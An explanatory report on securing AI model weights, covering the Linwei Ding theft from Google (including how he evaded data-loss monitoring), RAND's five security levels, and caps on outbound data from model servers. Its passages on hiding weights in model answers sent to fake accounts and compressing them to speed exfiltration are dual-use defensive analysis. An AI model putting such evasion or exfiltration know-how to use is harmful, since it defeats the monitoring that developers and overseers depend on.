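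In 2024, RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, presumably meaning LLaMA and miqu. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so neither leak is evidence of how well a company can protect weights it has shared with nobody.

### How the files left Google

Google gave Ding access to confidential files for his job, but not permission to take them away. He joined in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the controls around him:

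- Guards, cameras and badge readers protected the buildings, and some floors admitted only certain staff.
- Only employees whose work required it could open the most sensitive documents.
- A data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of the network. Google also logged files that staff sent to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox.
- Software compared badge scans with the location of each login and alerted the security team if an employee seemed to be in two places.
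- Google automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to China and some other countries.

Prosecutors had reason to make this list long because, under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The indictment therefore had to present Google's security as reasonable, and it is not an independent assessment of how well the controls worked.

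Ding evaded the monitoring by copying the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading the PDFs from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The indictment says this helped him avoid immediate detection but does not explain why. Presumably the monitoring checked for known files or labels, and the new PDFs matched neither.

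He uploaded more than 1,000 files over 346 days, an average of about three a day. The table compares what he did with what Google knew, according to the US Department of Justice.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account | Found the uploads only on 29 December 2023 |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become technology chief of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up | Nothing |
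| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai | Nothing |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Learned of it on 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Detected the upload and questioned him by 8 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies | Did not know about the first account |
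| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Did not yet know about his companies |

Google took more than 19 months to discover the first uploads, even though its records contained the evidence. Investigators found them only when they searched Ding's network history, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. On the same day, they watched footage from the entrance to his building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. Ding had asked the colleague to do this to make it look as if he was at work.

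Google missed its best chance to uncover the theft on 8 December, when it questioned Ding about files he had sent to a personal account. He said he wanted them as evidence of his work, signed a statement and kept his access for another three weeks. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files from a different cloud account to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. A search of his history on 8 December would probably have revealed his earlier uploads to that account, and Google might then have prevented the further copy.

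### What Ding took

The files were design documents. The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, covering Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines that hold TPUs and the graphics chips Google buys, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. None of the seven categories includes model weights, so a rival could use the documents to try to build a better data centre for training its own models, but could not use them to run Google's models.

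Reports differ on how much he took because they count different things. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files. At the trial, prosecutors spoke of more than 500 confidential files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict gives more than 2,000 pages, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) refers to hundreds of confidential documents.

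At 3 kilobytes a page, the text of 2,000 pages comes to about 6 megabytes. Kimi K3's weights are about 260,000 times as large. Diagrams and formatting would have made Ding's PDFs bigger, but still a tiny part of an engineer's normal traffic. He could not have pasted Kimi K3's weights into a note, and to move them over the same 346 days he would have had to upload 4.5 gigabytes every day.

### The verdict and the sentence

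On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had the required knowledge or intention when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. This weakness was already present in the indictment, where the documents that link Ding's plans to the Chinese government, including his application to a state talent programme, date from November and December 2023.

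On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026) reports a $2,500 fine in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

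Ding was appealing against his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three linked firms, and the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

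### What might have stopped Ding

A ban on USB drives would not have stopped Ding, because he sent the files over the network. The most direct control would have been to block uploads from company laptops to personal cloud accounts. That is awkward for Google, which sells cloud storage and whose staff use it all day, but it could have let its engineers upload to company accounts and blocked all other uploads.

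Google could also have shown its most sensitive documents only on terminals that display a page without letting anyone copy its text. This would have blocked Ding's method, which depended on copying text into another program, but he could still have photographed the screen. At ten seconds a page, photographing 2,000 pages would have taken less than six hours. The control would have made the theft more conspicuous and might have deterred him, but the theft would still have been practical.

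The same two controls would leave far fewer ways to copy weights. Nobody can photograph a terabyte of numbers in a reasonable time, and few engineers need a copy of the weights on a laptop. Ding's success is therefore weak evidence of whether an engineer could have taken the weights of Google's Gemini model from the same network. But his case shows that a company can record a theft for months without noticing it, and the same could happen with weights if nobody looks at the logs.

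### Other reported thefts

As of early December 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model seems to have publicly confirmed that someone stole its weights. In October 2022, however, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a smaller company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and its image model then spread as a torrent. Unlike Meta and Mistral, NovelAI had not given the model to the person who leaked it, so controls on its own systems, such as keeping weights out of code repositories, could have helped prevent the leak.

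Companies have also accused each other's employees of taking files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before leaving to join OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month, and OpenAI rejected the accusations. The complaints give only xAI's side, and trade secret disputes don't always involve weights, as Ding's case shows. Some of the most prominent accusations between AI companies concern distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model and doesn't require stealing any files.

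### Why a lack of known thefts proves little

Someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original file in place, and customers can keep using the model as before. The owner can therefore learn of the theft only from a record of the copying or from the later actions of whoever has the copy.

These thefts came to light because of what the people responsible did afterwards. Those who took LLaMA and miqu posted them publicly. Google examined Ding's old uploads because he had introduced himself at an investor conference as the head of a rival company. An intelligence service that wanted a model for its own use would do neither, and it would probably try harder than Ding to keep its transfers out of the logs.

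A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the theft only in July 2024, from a newspaper. An outsider counting incidents at OpenAI would have missed this one for more than a year.

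A year without a publicly known theft is weak evidence that no theft occurred if few thefts become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone stole a particular company's weights last year, and that one in ten such thefts would be public by now. If no theft has become public, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. If half of all thefts became public, the estimate would fall to about 11 percent. Nobody knows the actual disclosure rate, but for theft by a capable state it is probably closer to one in ten, or lower.

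The known cases are also a poor sample for judging controls. They over-represent people who wanted an audience or took few precautions, and they leave out every attempt that a control defeated. Google may have stopped other employees who tried to take files before or after Ding, but a blocked upload rarely leads to an indictment. Without knowing how many thefts were attempted, researchers cannot work out what share a control prevents.

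## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Too few thefts become public for a count of them to show how well a company protects its weights. In 2024 Sella Nevo, four colleagues at RAND and a co-author at Pattern Labs proposed judging a company by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. Their report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. AI companies and their critics still use this scale.

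### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind each operation. The same attackers can therefore fall into different classes. A skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it makes opportunistic attempts on many targets and as OC3 when it spends months on one.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operations |
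|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security skills | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacking |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic professional hacking |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups |
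| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations. A company that can stop OC4 but not OC5 operations is therefore relying on no leading state making it a top priority.

The budgets leave out what an attacker has already built. A state that has spent years finding software flaws can use them against many targets, so another operation costs much less than developing the attack from scratch.

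Insiders fit the scale awkwardly. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight attacks and how feasible they are

The researchers reviewed published sources and interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists, six came from the information security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The company staff knew the systems that needed protecting, but they may have had a stake in which measures seemed reasonable.

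The resulting list has 38 attacks in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing login credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual ways into data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

The researchers included an attack if they found a real case of it or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. They also included some newer attacks that most of the experts who commented on them thought likely.

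The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are the scores for some attacks that matter for copying:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
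| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

For these scores, the experts imagined an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief still needed other attacks to steal them. The scores are therefore not the chances of stealing the weights.

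RAND used the scores to assign each defence to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. By this rule, defences against armed break-ins belong at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Nine attacks score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, although RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

### What each level adds

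A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" attackers of the matching class. The wording for SL5 is weaker and requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most OC5 operations. Each level includes the controls from the levels below it. The table shows only what RAND (2024) recommends on copying and omits its other controls, such as those on passwords, software updates and staff training.

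| Level | Storage and copies | Ports and devices | Physical access | Outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted, mostly with cloud providers; no limit on copies | No specific limit | The cloud provider's guards | No limit |
| SL2 | On servers only, never on laptops; every copy must meet the same rules | Training not to plug in untrusted devices | Authorised people only; a log of visitors | No unencrypted weights over public channels |
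| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines; at most 20 people can make copies | USB ports off for unapproved devices | Two locked doors or checkpoints; regular searches for devices | A cap for staff who run their own code, such as 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | A setup physically separate from other systems | USB ports removed or filled with epoxy; no phones or drives nearby | No entry for one or two people without further approval | A hardware cap on all network connections, such as 5% of the weights' size a year |
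| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamperproof hardware | Ports physically removed or disabled | Armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspections of devices | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by all routes |

Employees would notice the biggest change at SL3, where they can no longer simply open the file. RAND suggests three ways for them to work with the weights without being able to take them:

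- They can use a few functions that the security team has reviewed, such as sending the model text and receiving its answer.
- They can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but only a small amount of output can leave.
- They can work freely in a room whose computers have no outside connections, provided nobody carries electronic devices in or out.

The functions need careful review because even if one returns only a single weight at a time, an employee could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. Much of the software that researchers use to debug models and study their internals gives full access to the weights, so a company would have to replace it or confine it to an isolated room.

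The higher levels also require more layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If the layers were independent and an attacker had a 10 percent chance of beating each one, the chance of beating two would be 1 percent and of beating four 0.01 percent. The attacker's chances would be much higher if one administrator controlled several layers.

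In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. One of SL5's two storage options depends on hardware that can run a model but cannot output the weights, and the researchers knew of no such device. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and other specialists published a draft SL5 standard in 2026.

### An employee with a portable drive

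An employee who can read the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 terabytes, could bring a 2-terabyte drive to work and copy them in 26 minutes at a gigabyte a second.

At SL1, none of the measures RAND lists would reliably stop the employee. The weights may even be on the employee's own laptop, which SL1 does not forbid. A log records which account opened the weights and when, so the company might identify the thief later.

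At SL2, the weights are on a server in a guarded building. To take them out on a portable drive, an employee would first have to copy the file to a machine with a working port. SL2 forbids that copy, but the company may comply by searching for such copies regularly instead of blocking them. A search the next morning would not stop an employee who had already left with the drive. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

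SL3 is the first level that should stop the theft, because the employee loses the ability to read the file directly. What stops them depends on how they work:

- If they use reviewed functions, they never have a file to copy.
- If they run their own code, RAND suggests limiting their output to 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate the theft would take 130 years. If all 50 people in RAND's example of such a scheme conspired, they would still need 31 months.
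- If they work in an isolated room, they may not bring in the drive, and the computers' ports do not work.

The few people who can make full copies need approval from several others each time, including a senior executive. However, SL3 still permits approved USB devices, so exceptions could accumulate, as they did under the Pentagon's ban, until one leaves a port that a thief can use.

SL4 makes it harder to bypass these controls by going to the server itself. The employee cannot bring a storage drive near the server, which has no usable USB port. Even with an accomplice, they would need someone else's approval to enter. If they removed a disk, they would have only encrypted weights, because confidential computing keeps the key inside the chip.

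At SL5, some storage devices can leave the isolated network, but only after several people have reviewed their contents. Each device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, so a thief would need at least 100 approved removals to take a full copy. A monthly limit on removals would spread these over more than two and a half years.

### How much the levels can show

The feasibility scores are expert judgements. Nobody has measured how often attackers defeat a company's security at each level. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and each published score is a rough midpoint of their opinions rather than a calculated average.

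The scores also assume a target with SL1 protection. They help a company decide which defences to build, but they do not estimate an attacker's chance of success against a company that has built them. RAND attaches no percentage to "likely thwart", so two people could agree that a company is at SL3 and still disagree widely about the risk of theft.

RAND also treats a score of 1 as infeasible, although that score allows up to a 20 percent chance that an attack succeeds, which is a serious risk if many attackers try.

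A company can also complete every item on a list and still have weights that are easy to steal. For example, a thief can bypass the main site's defences by taking a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server. RAND partly addresses this by including tests in the lists. SL2 requires an outside security review. SL3 requires a test by an elite outside team that is given employee credentials, the system's code and substantial funding. At SL4 the company must keep trying to extract information from its own protected systems. Passing these tests is better evidence of security than completing a checklist, but no hired team can fully imitate 1,000 specialists working for years.

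RAND's researchers expected the lists to need corrections and did not present them as a standard. The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens for safety, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The experts also debated limits on outbound data heatedly, but they overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing and well-run basic security.

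For Kimi K3, the suggested SL5 limit allows more data out than the SL4 cap. The SL4 cap of 5 percent would let 78 gigabytes a year leave over the network, while the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month would allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 38 percent of the model. A company at SL5 would still have to apply the SL4 cap to its network and review everything that people carried out, but a fixed monthly allowance protects small models less than large ones.

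RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

The scale has changed little since 2024. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to research insights in 2026, they renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 but reprinted the original definitions of the levels and attacker classes. Those classes measure attackers in people, time and money, which may become misleading as AI does more of the hacking. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A lone hacker with a strong AI model might now carry out an operation that RAND would have expected to need a team.

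### Where AI companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also estimates that the leading companies were roughly at SL3 in spring 2026. It gives no method for this estimate and does not compare the companies individually.

The details it gives about Anthropic's security are mixed. Anthropic had adopted one SL4 measure, which lets machines run only approved programs. It also limited outbound data, but enforced the limit at the network level, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement. However, in March the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code program, and in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach its Mythos Preview model. Neither incident was a reported theft of weights, but the contractor incident counts against an SL3 rating because SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself.

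Other evidence covers what companies plan or recommend, which may differ from what they have built. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in April 2026, has since raised its security standard for misuse risks to a level called Security Level 2+. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND designed SL3 to stop the same kinds of attacker, but a company could add some measures against them without adopting the full SL3 list.

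*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reports that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, and that their security would prevent extremists from stealing the weights. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist groups in OC3, so a company that could stop all such groups would meet part of the definition of SL3, which also requires stopping insiders and criminal gangs.

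Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for all developers. The third version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recommended a higher level, SL4, and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That recommendation does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's own goals, but the public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers. This is a sensible precaution, though it leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging the company's level.

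The SL3 estimate is plausible, but it rests largely on one commentator's judgement. It is consistent with the IAPS report, which drew on consultations with 21 experts and concluded that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The IAPS work is not fully independent of RAND's, because Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both the IAPS report and RAND's 2026 report on research insights.

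### Nevo's proposal for a national effort

Nevo argued in 2025 that market forces would not produce enough security. A company suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that spend less.

He therefore proposed a two- to three-year US government programme, with the White House coordinating defence, intelligence and science agencies. It would pay for research on secure chips and software, develop ways to screen staff, and map the supply chains for AI hardware. It would also prepare a highly secure data centre, starting with a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that run trained models but do not train large new ones. A full-scale facility would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and operate it through partnerships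 like those that run the US national laboratories.

Nevo also wanted the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and employee credentials, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The exercises could provide some of the evidence RAND's levels lack, because the attackers would come from institutions capable of OC4 and OC5 operations. However, a quarterly exercise would still be much smaller than an OC5 operation that lasts for years.

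The proposal depends on developing SL5 tools without deploying them immediately. Nevo argued that developing the tools would not slow AI progress, because companies and agencies could wait to deploy them until a model became important enough to national security. Deploying them would be disruptive, since RAND's version of SL5 puts security ahead of keeping a service running and severely restricts how staff work with the weights.

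Waiting also gives thieves time to take a dangerous model before its owner moves it somewhere safer. Nevo proposed using the pilot sites as emergency facilities for models whose importance became clear only after training. That would shorten the exposure, but it would not protect a model copied before the move.

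## Limits on outbound data from servers that hold weights

The answers that a server running an AI model sends out are tiny compared with the model's weights, so a developer can cap outgoing data at roughly what its customers need. A thief who has broken into the server then needs a long time to get the weights out, giving the developer that long to notice. RAND recommends such caps from SL3 upwards.

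### Whether the answers stay smaller than the model

A single answer from a model contains little data, but a popular model produces billions of answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2024, is an early and detailed case for capping outbound data. It treats the ratio of a model's total output to its size as the main uncertainty.

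Greenblatt cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day. If one model had produced all of it and the cap were set at that level, a thief who controlled all the traffic could take Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in 2.6 days.

The developer therefore has to shrink the answers. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate runs both inside and outside the protected data centre. Because both copies make the same predictions about what the strong model will write, the inner servers need to send only enough data to correct them. In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, this brought answers below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt hoped for a tenth of a bit, but thought that would take further measures. Assuming four tokens to every three words, 1 bit per token would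 extend the 2.6 days to about three months, and a tenth of a bit to about two and a half years.

A developer can also avoid sending some text out of the servers, such as customers' own questions, which they already have, and the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts, which they rarely need. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. The strong model would only answer questions from a weaker "gateway" model, using very few bits, and the gateway would write the full reply.

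Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as much text as it was trained on, and perhaps much less, because a company expecting more use than that would do better to spend more on training. This range is too wide to settle whether a model's total output would be smaller than its weights. By the rule of thumb Greenblatt used, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. If it generates the same amount at a tenth of a bit per token, its total output comes to 2 bits per weight, half the size of a model stored at four bits. If it generates 100 times as much, the output is 50 times the size of the model. A cap therefore suits an expensive model with limited use better than a cheap, widely used one.

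A reader made a similar objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If each customer session leaked 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model, the theft would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but 5.5 months at a billion. The response was that the idea does need total output and weights to be of comparable size, but that this was reasonably likely for a company's most capable model.

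Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that a cap on outbound data could cheaply force thieves to attempt physical theft, and a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. Both figures are guesses by a researcher who disclaimed any expertise in security. Greenblatt also pointed out that an intruder could secretly run the model on the owner's machines without removing the weights, which a cap would do little to prevent.

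### Anthropic's limit

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It considered these limits more specific to protecting weights than most of its other new controls, which followed the practice of security-conscious companies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report on the new measures, calls the limits experimental.

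Unusual outbound traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits on outbound data so low that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. It also reported an immediate benefit, because staff had to work out what data was leaving and why. The company thought it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

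Anthropic listed the limit first among ten notable security controls in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. It said the limit made copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the company's aim of making undetected theft very difficult.

None of these documents gives the size of the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would delay a theft. Copying out a 2-terabyte model would take two days at a terabyte a day and five and a half years at a gigabyte a day. Publishing the number might help a thief plan, but without it "preliminary" could describe a cap of either size.

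The February report also excludes some of the attackers that a cap would be most useful against. Anthropic's protections for these models do not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders who can access the systems that process weights. An intruder who has already taken over a model server and can wait for months is probably more like those attackers than like an ordinary criminal gang.

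A cap also has to cover every place that holds a copy. Anthropic's main models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own service. In 2025 Anthropic required these partners to have equivalent security and named nine kinds of control, including audit logs and penetration tests. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include outbound limits. The developer also has to send whole models to new data centres, so the cap needs exceptions for large transfers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls.

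In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers it uses to screen for misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Gaps in an outbound limit could also go unnoticed for a long time, but a company could find them by regularly trying to send a large dummy file past the limit.

### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate how long a thief would need to send a model's weights out through a capped connection. They assume the thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but cannot enter the building with a USB drive. The provider limits the connection to what customers need and checks that everything leaving looks like an ordinary answer. The thief therefore has to hide the weights in answers the model sends to fake customer accounts.

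The time needed is the size of the model divided by the outbound data that the thief can use each day:

days = (model size × fraction left after shrinking) ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × usable fraction)

The example model has 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, because Brown and colleagues expected a larger number to attract attention. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and at most a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. Together the accounts could extract 4.8 × 10⁹ bits, or 600 megabytes, a day, so the theft would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. With no cap or inspection, a connection of one gigabit per second could carry the same file in eight hours.

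The other part of the estimate is *p*, the chance that the defender notices the theft on any given day. The thief goes undetected for *n* days with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.001, which gives the thief about a 0.2 percent chance of going undetected for a theft that takes 6,000 days. If the thief first shrinks the model 32-fold, the theft takes about 188 days and the chance rises to 83 percent.

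The best case for the defender is a service that sends only text. The table applies the same formulas to services that also send each user one image a day, then half an hour of speech, then half an hour of video.

| What users receive | Time for the full model | Chance undetected | Time if shrunk 32-fold | Chance undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 4 days | 99.6% |
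| Text, images and speech | 6 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| Text, images, speech and video | 4 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

According to the paper's summary, shrinking a model cuts the time needed to steal it from months to days. This matches the row with images, but for text alone the time falls from 16 years to six months. After six months, a thief would have an older model, but it might still be ahead of the best open-weight models.

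A developer can offer images and video without giving up the long times in the top row. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble images, speech and video for the user. The language model's servers would then need to send only text, so the developer could cap their outbound data at the rate text requires. The image and video models would still have a looser cap, which would leave them less protected than the language model.

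The daily risk of detection is the least reliable number in the estimate. Brown and colleagues call it highly situational. If the defender had a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of completing it over 188 days would fall from 83 to 15 percent.

The estimate also assumes that the daily risk stays the same however fast the thief works, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore always favours using 200,000 accounts over 2,000, although that many fake accounts are surely easier to spot. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to the data taken that day, the thief's overall risk would depend almost entirely on the total amount taken, and working slowly would bring no advantage. Compressing the model would still help the thief, because there would be less to take. The warning about compression therefore holds without the assumption of constant daily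 risk, although the exact percentages would change.

### Whether a shrunken model still works

The estimate depends on the claim that a thief can shrink a model 32-fold and still have something worth stealing. In a 2024 workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika reported that compressing a model up to 16-fold did little harm to it. The 2026 version raises this to between 16-fold and 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs".

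A company that serves customers needs its compressed model to run quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this approach on two small Alibaba models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. After the repair, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
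|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model's results partly support the claim. At 1.15 bits per weight, the model lost only 1.6 points, though this is 14-fold compression, which the paper rounds up to 16. At 0.58 bits, it lost 8 points, about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

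The larger model's results do not support the claim. It lost 5 points at 3 bits per weight. At 1.5 bits, it lost 22 points, nearly half its advantage over guessing, and scored below the original 1.5-billion-weight model. A thief who compressed a stolen frontier model until it was this badly damaged might do better to download an open model.

However, the smaller model was repaired by training on a billion tokens and the larger one on only 50 million, so the larger one received about 90 times less training per weight. A thief could train on much more, since even a billion tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what Alibaba used to train the original. More repair would probably have raised the larger model's score, but nobody knows by how much.

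The paper also suggests that very large models may be easier to compress, based on a test with the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Brown and colleagues compressed it to a tenth of a bit per weight, making it 160 times smaller, and the restored weights were still close to the originals on average. But they lacked the resources to evaluate this model fully, so the result doesn't show whether it could still answer questions.

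That result warrants caution. If weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, the information-theoretic limit is that a method using a tenth of a bit per weight could remove at most 13 percent of the squared error from replacing every weight with the average. Real weights have some structure, so a method can do better, but near-perfect copies at this size would require a great deal of structure. An average error can also look small because the weights themselves are small.

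The 188-day estimate assumes 32-fold compression, or half a bit per weight, which is smaller than any copy tested on the exam. The scores better support eightfold compression, which lowered the 1.5-billion-weight model's score by one point. With eightfold compression, the text-only theft would take 750 days and the thief would have a 47 percent chance of success. That is much better for the defender than 188 days, but the thief's chance is still far above the 0.2 percent for an uncompressed model.

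These multiples also start from 16 bits per weight, but most of Kimi K3's weights take up four. At 600 megabytes a day, sending out its published files would take 2,600 days. Compressing them to half a bit per weight would cut this to about 290 days, a ninefold reduction rather than the 32-fold reduction from 16 bits.

Under RAND's SL4 cap of 5 percent of the weights' size a year, a full copy would take 20 years to send out, but a copy compressed to 1/32 of that size would take seven and a half months. An owner should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, but nobody has published a reliable figure for that size on a frontier model.

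Another defence could be to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this by training a small model on 100 million tokens to resist compression, but it became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. At best, that would add about 19 days to a 188-day theft.

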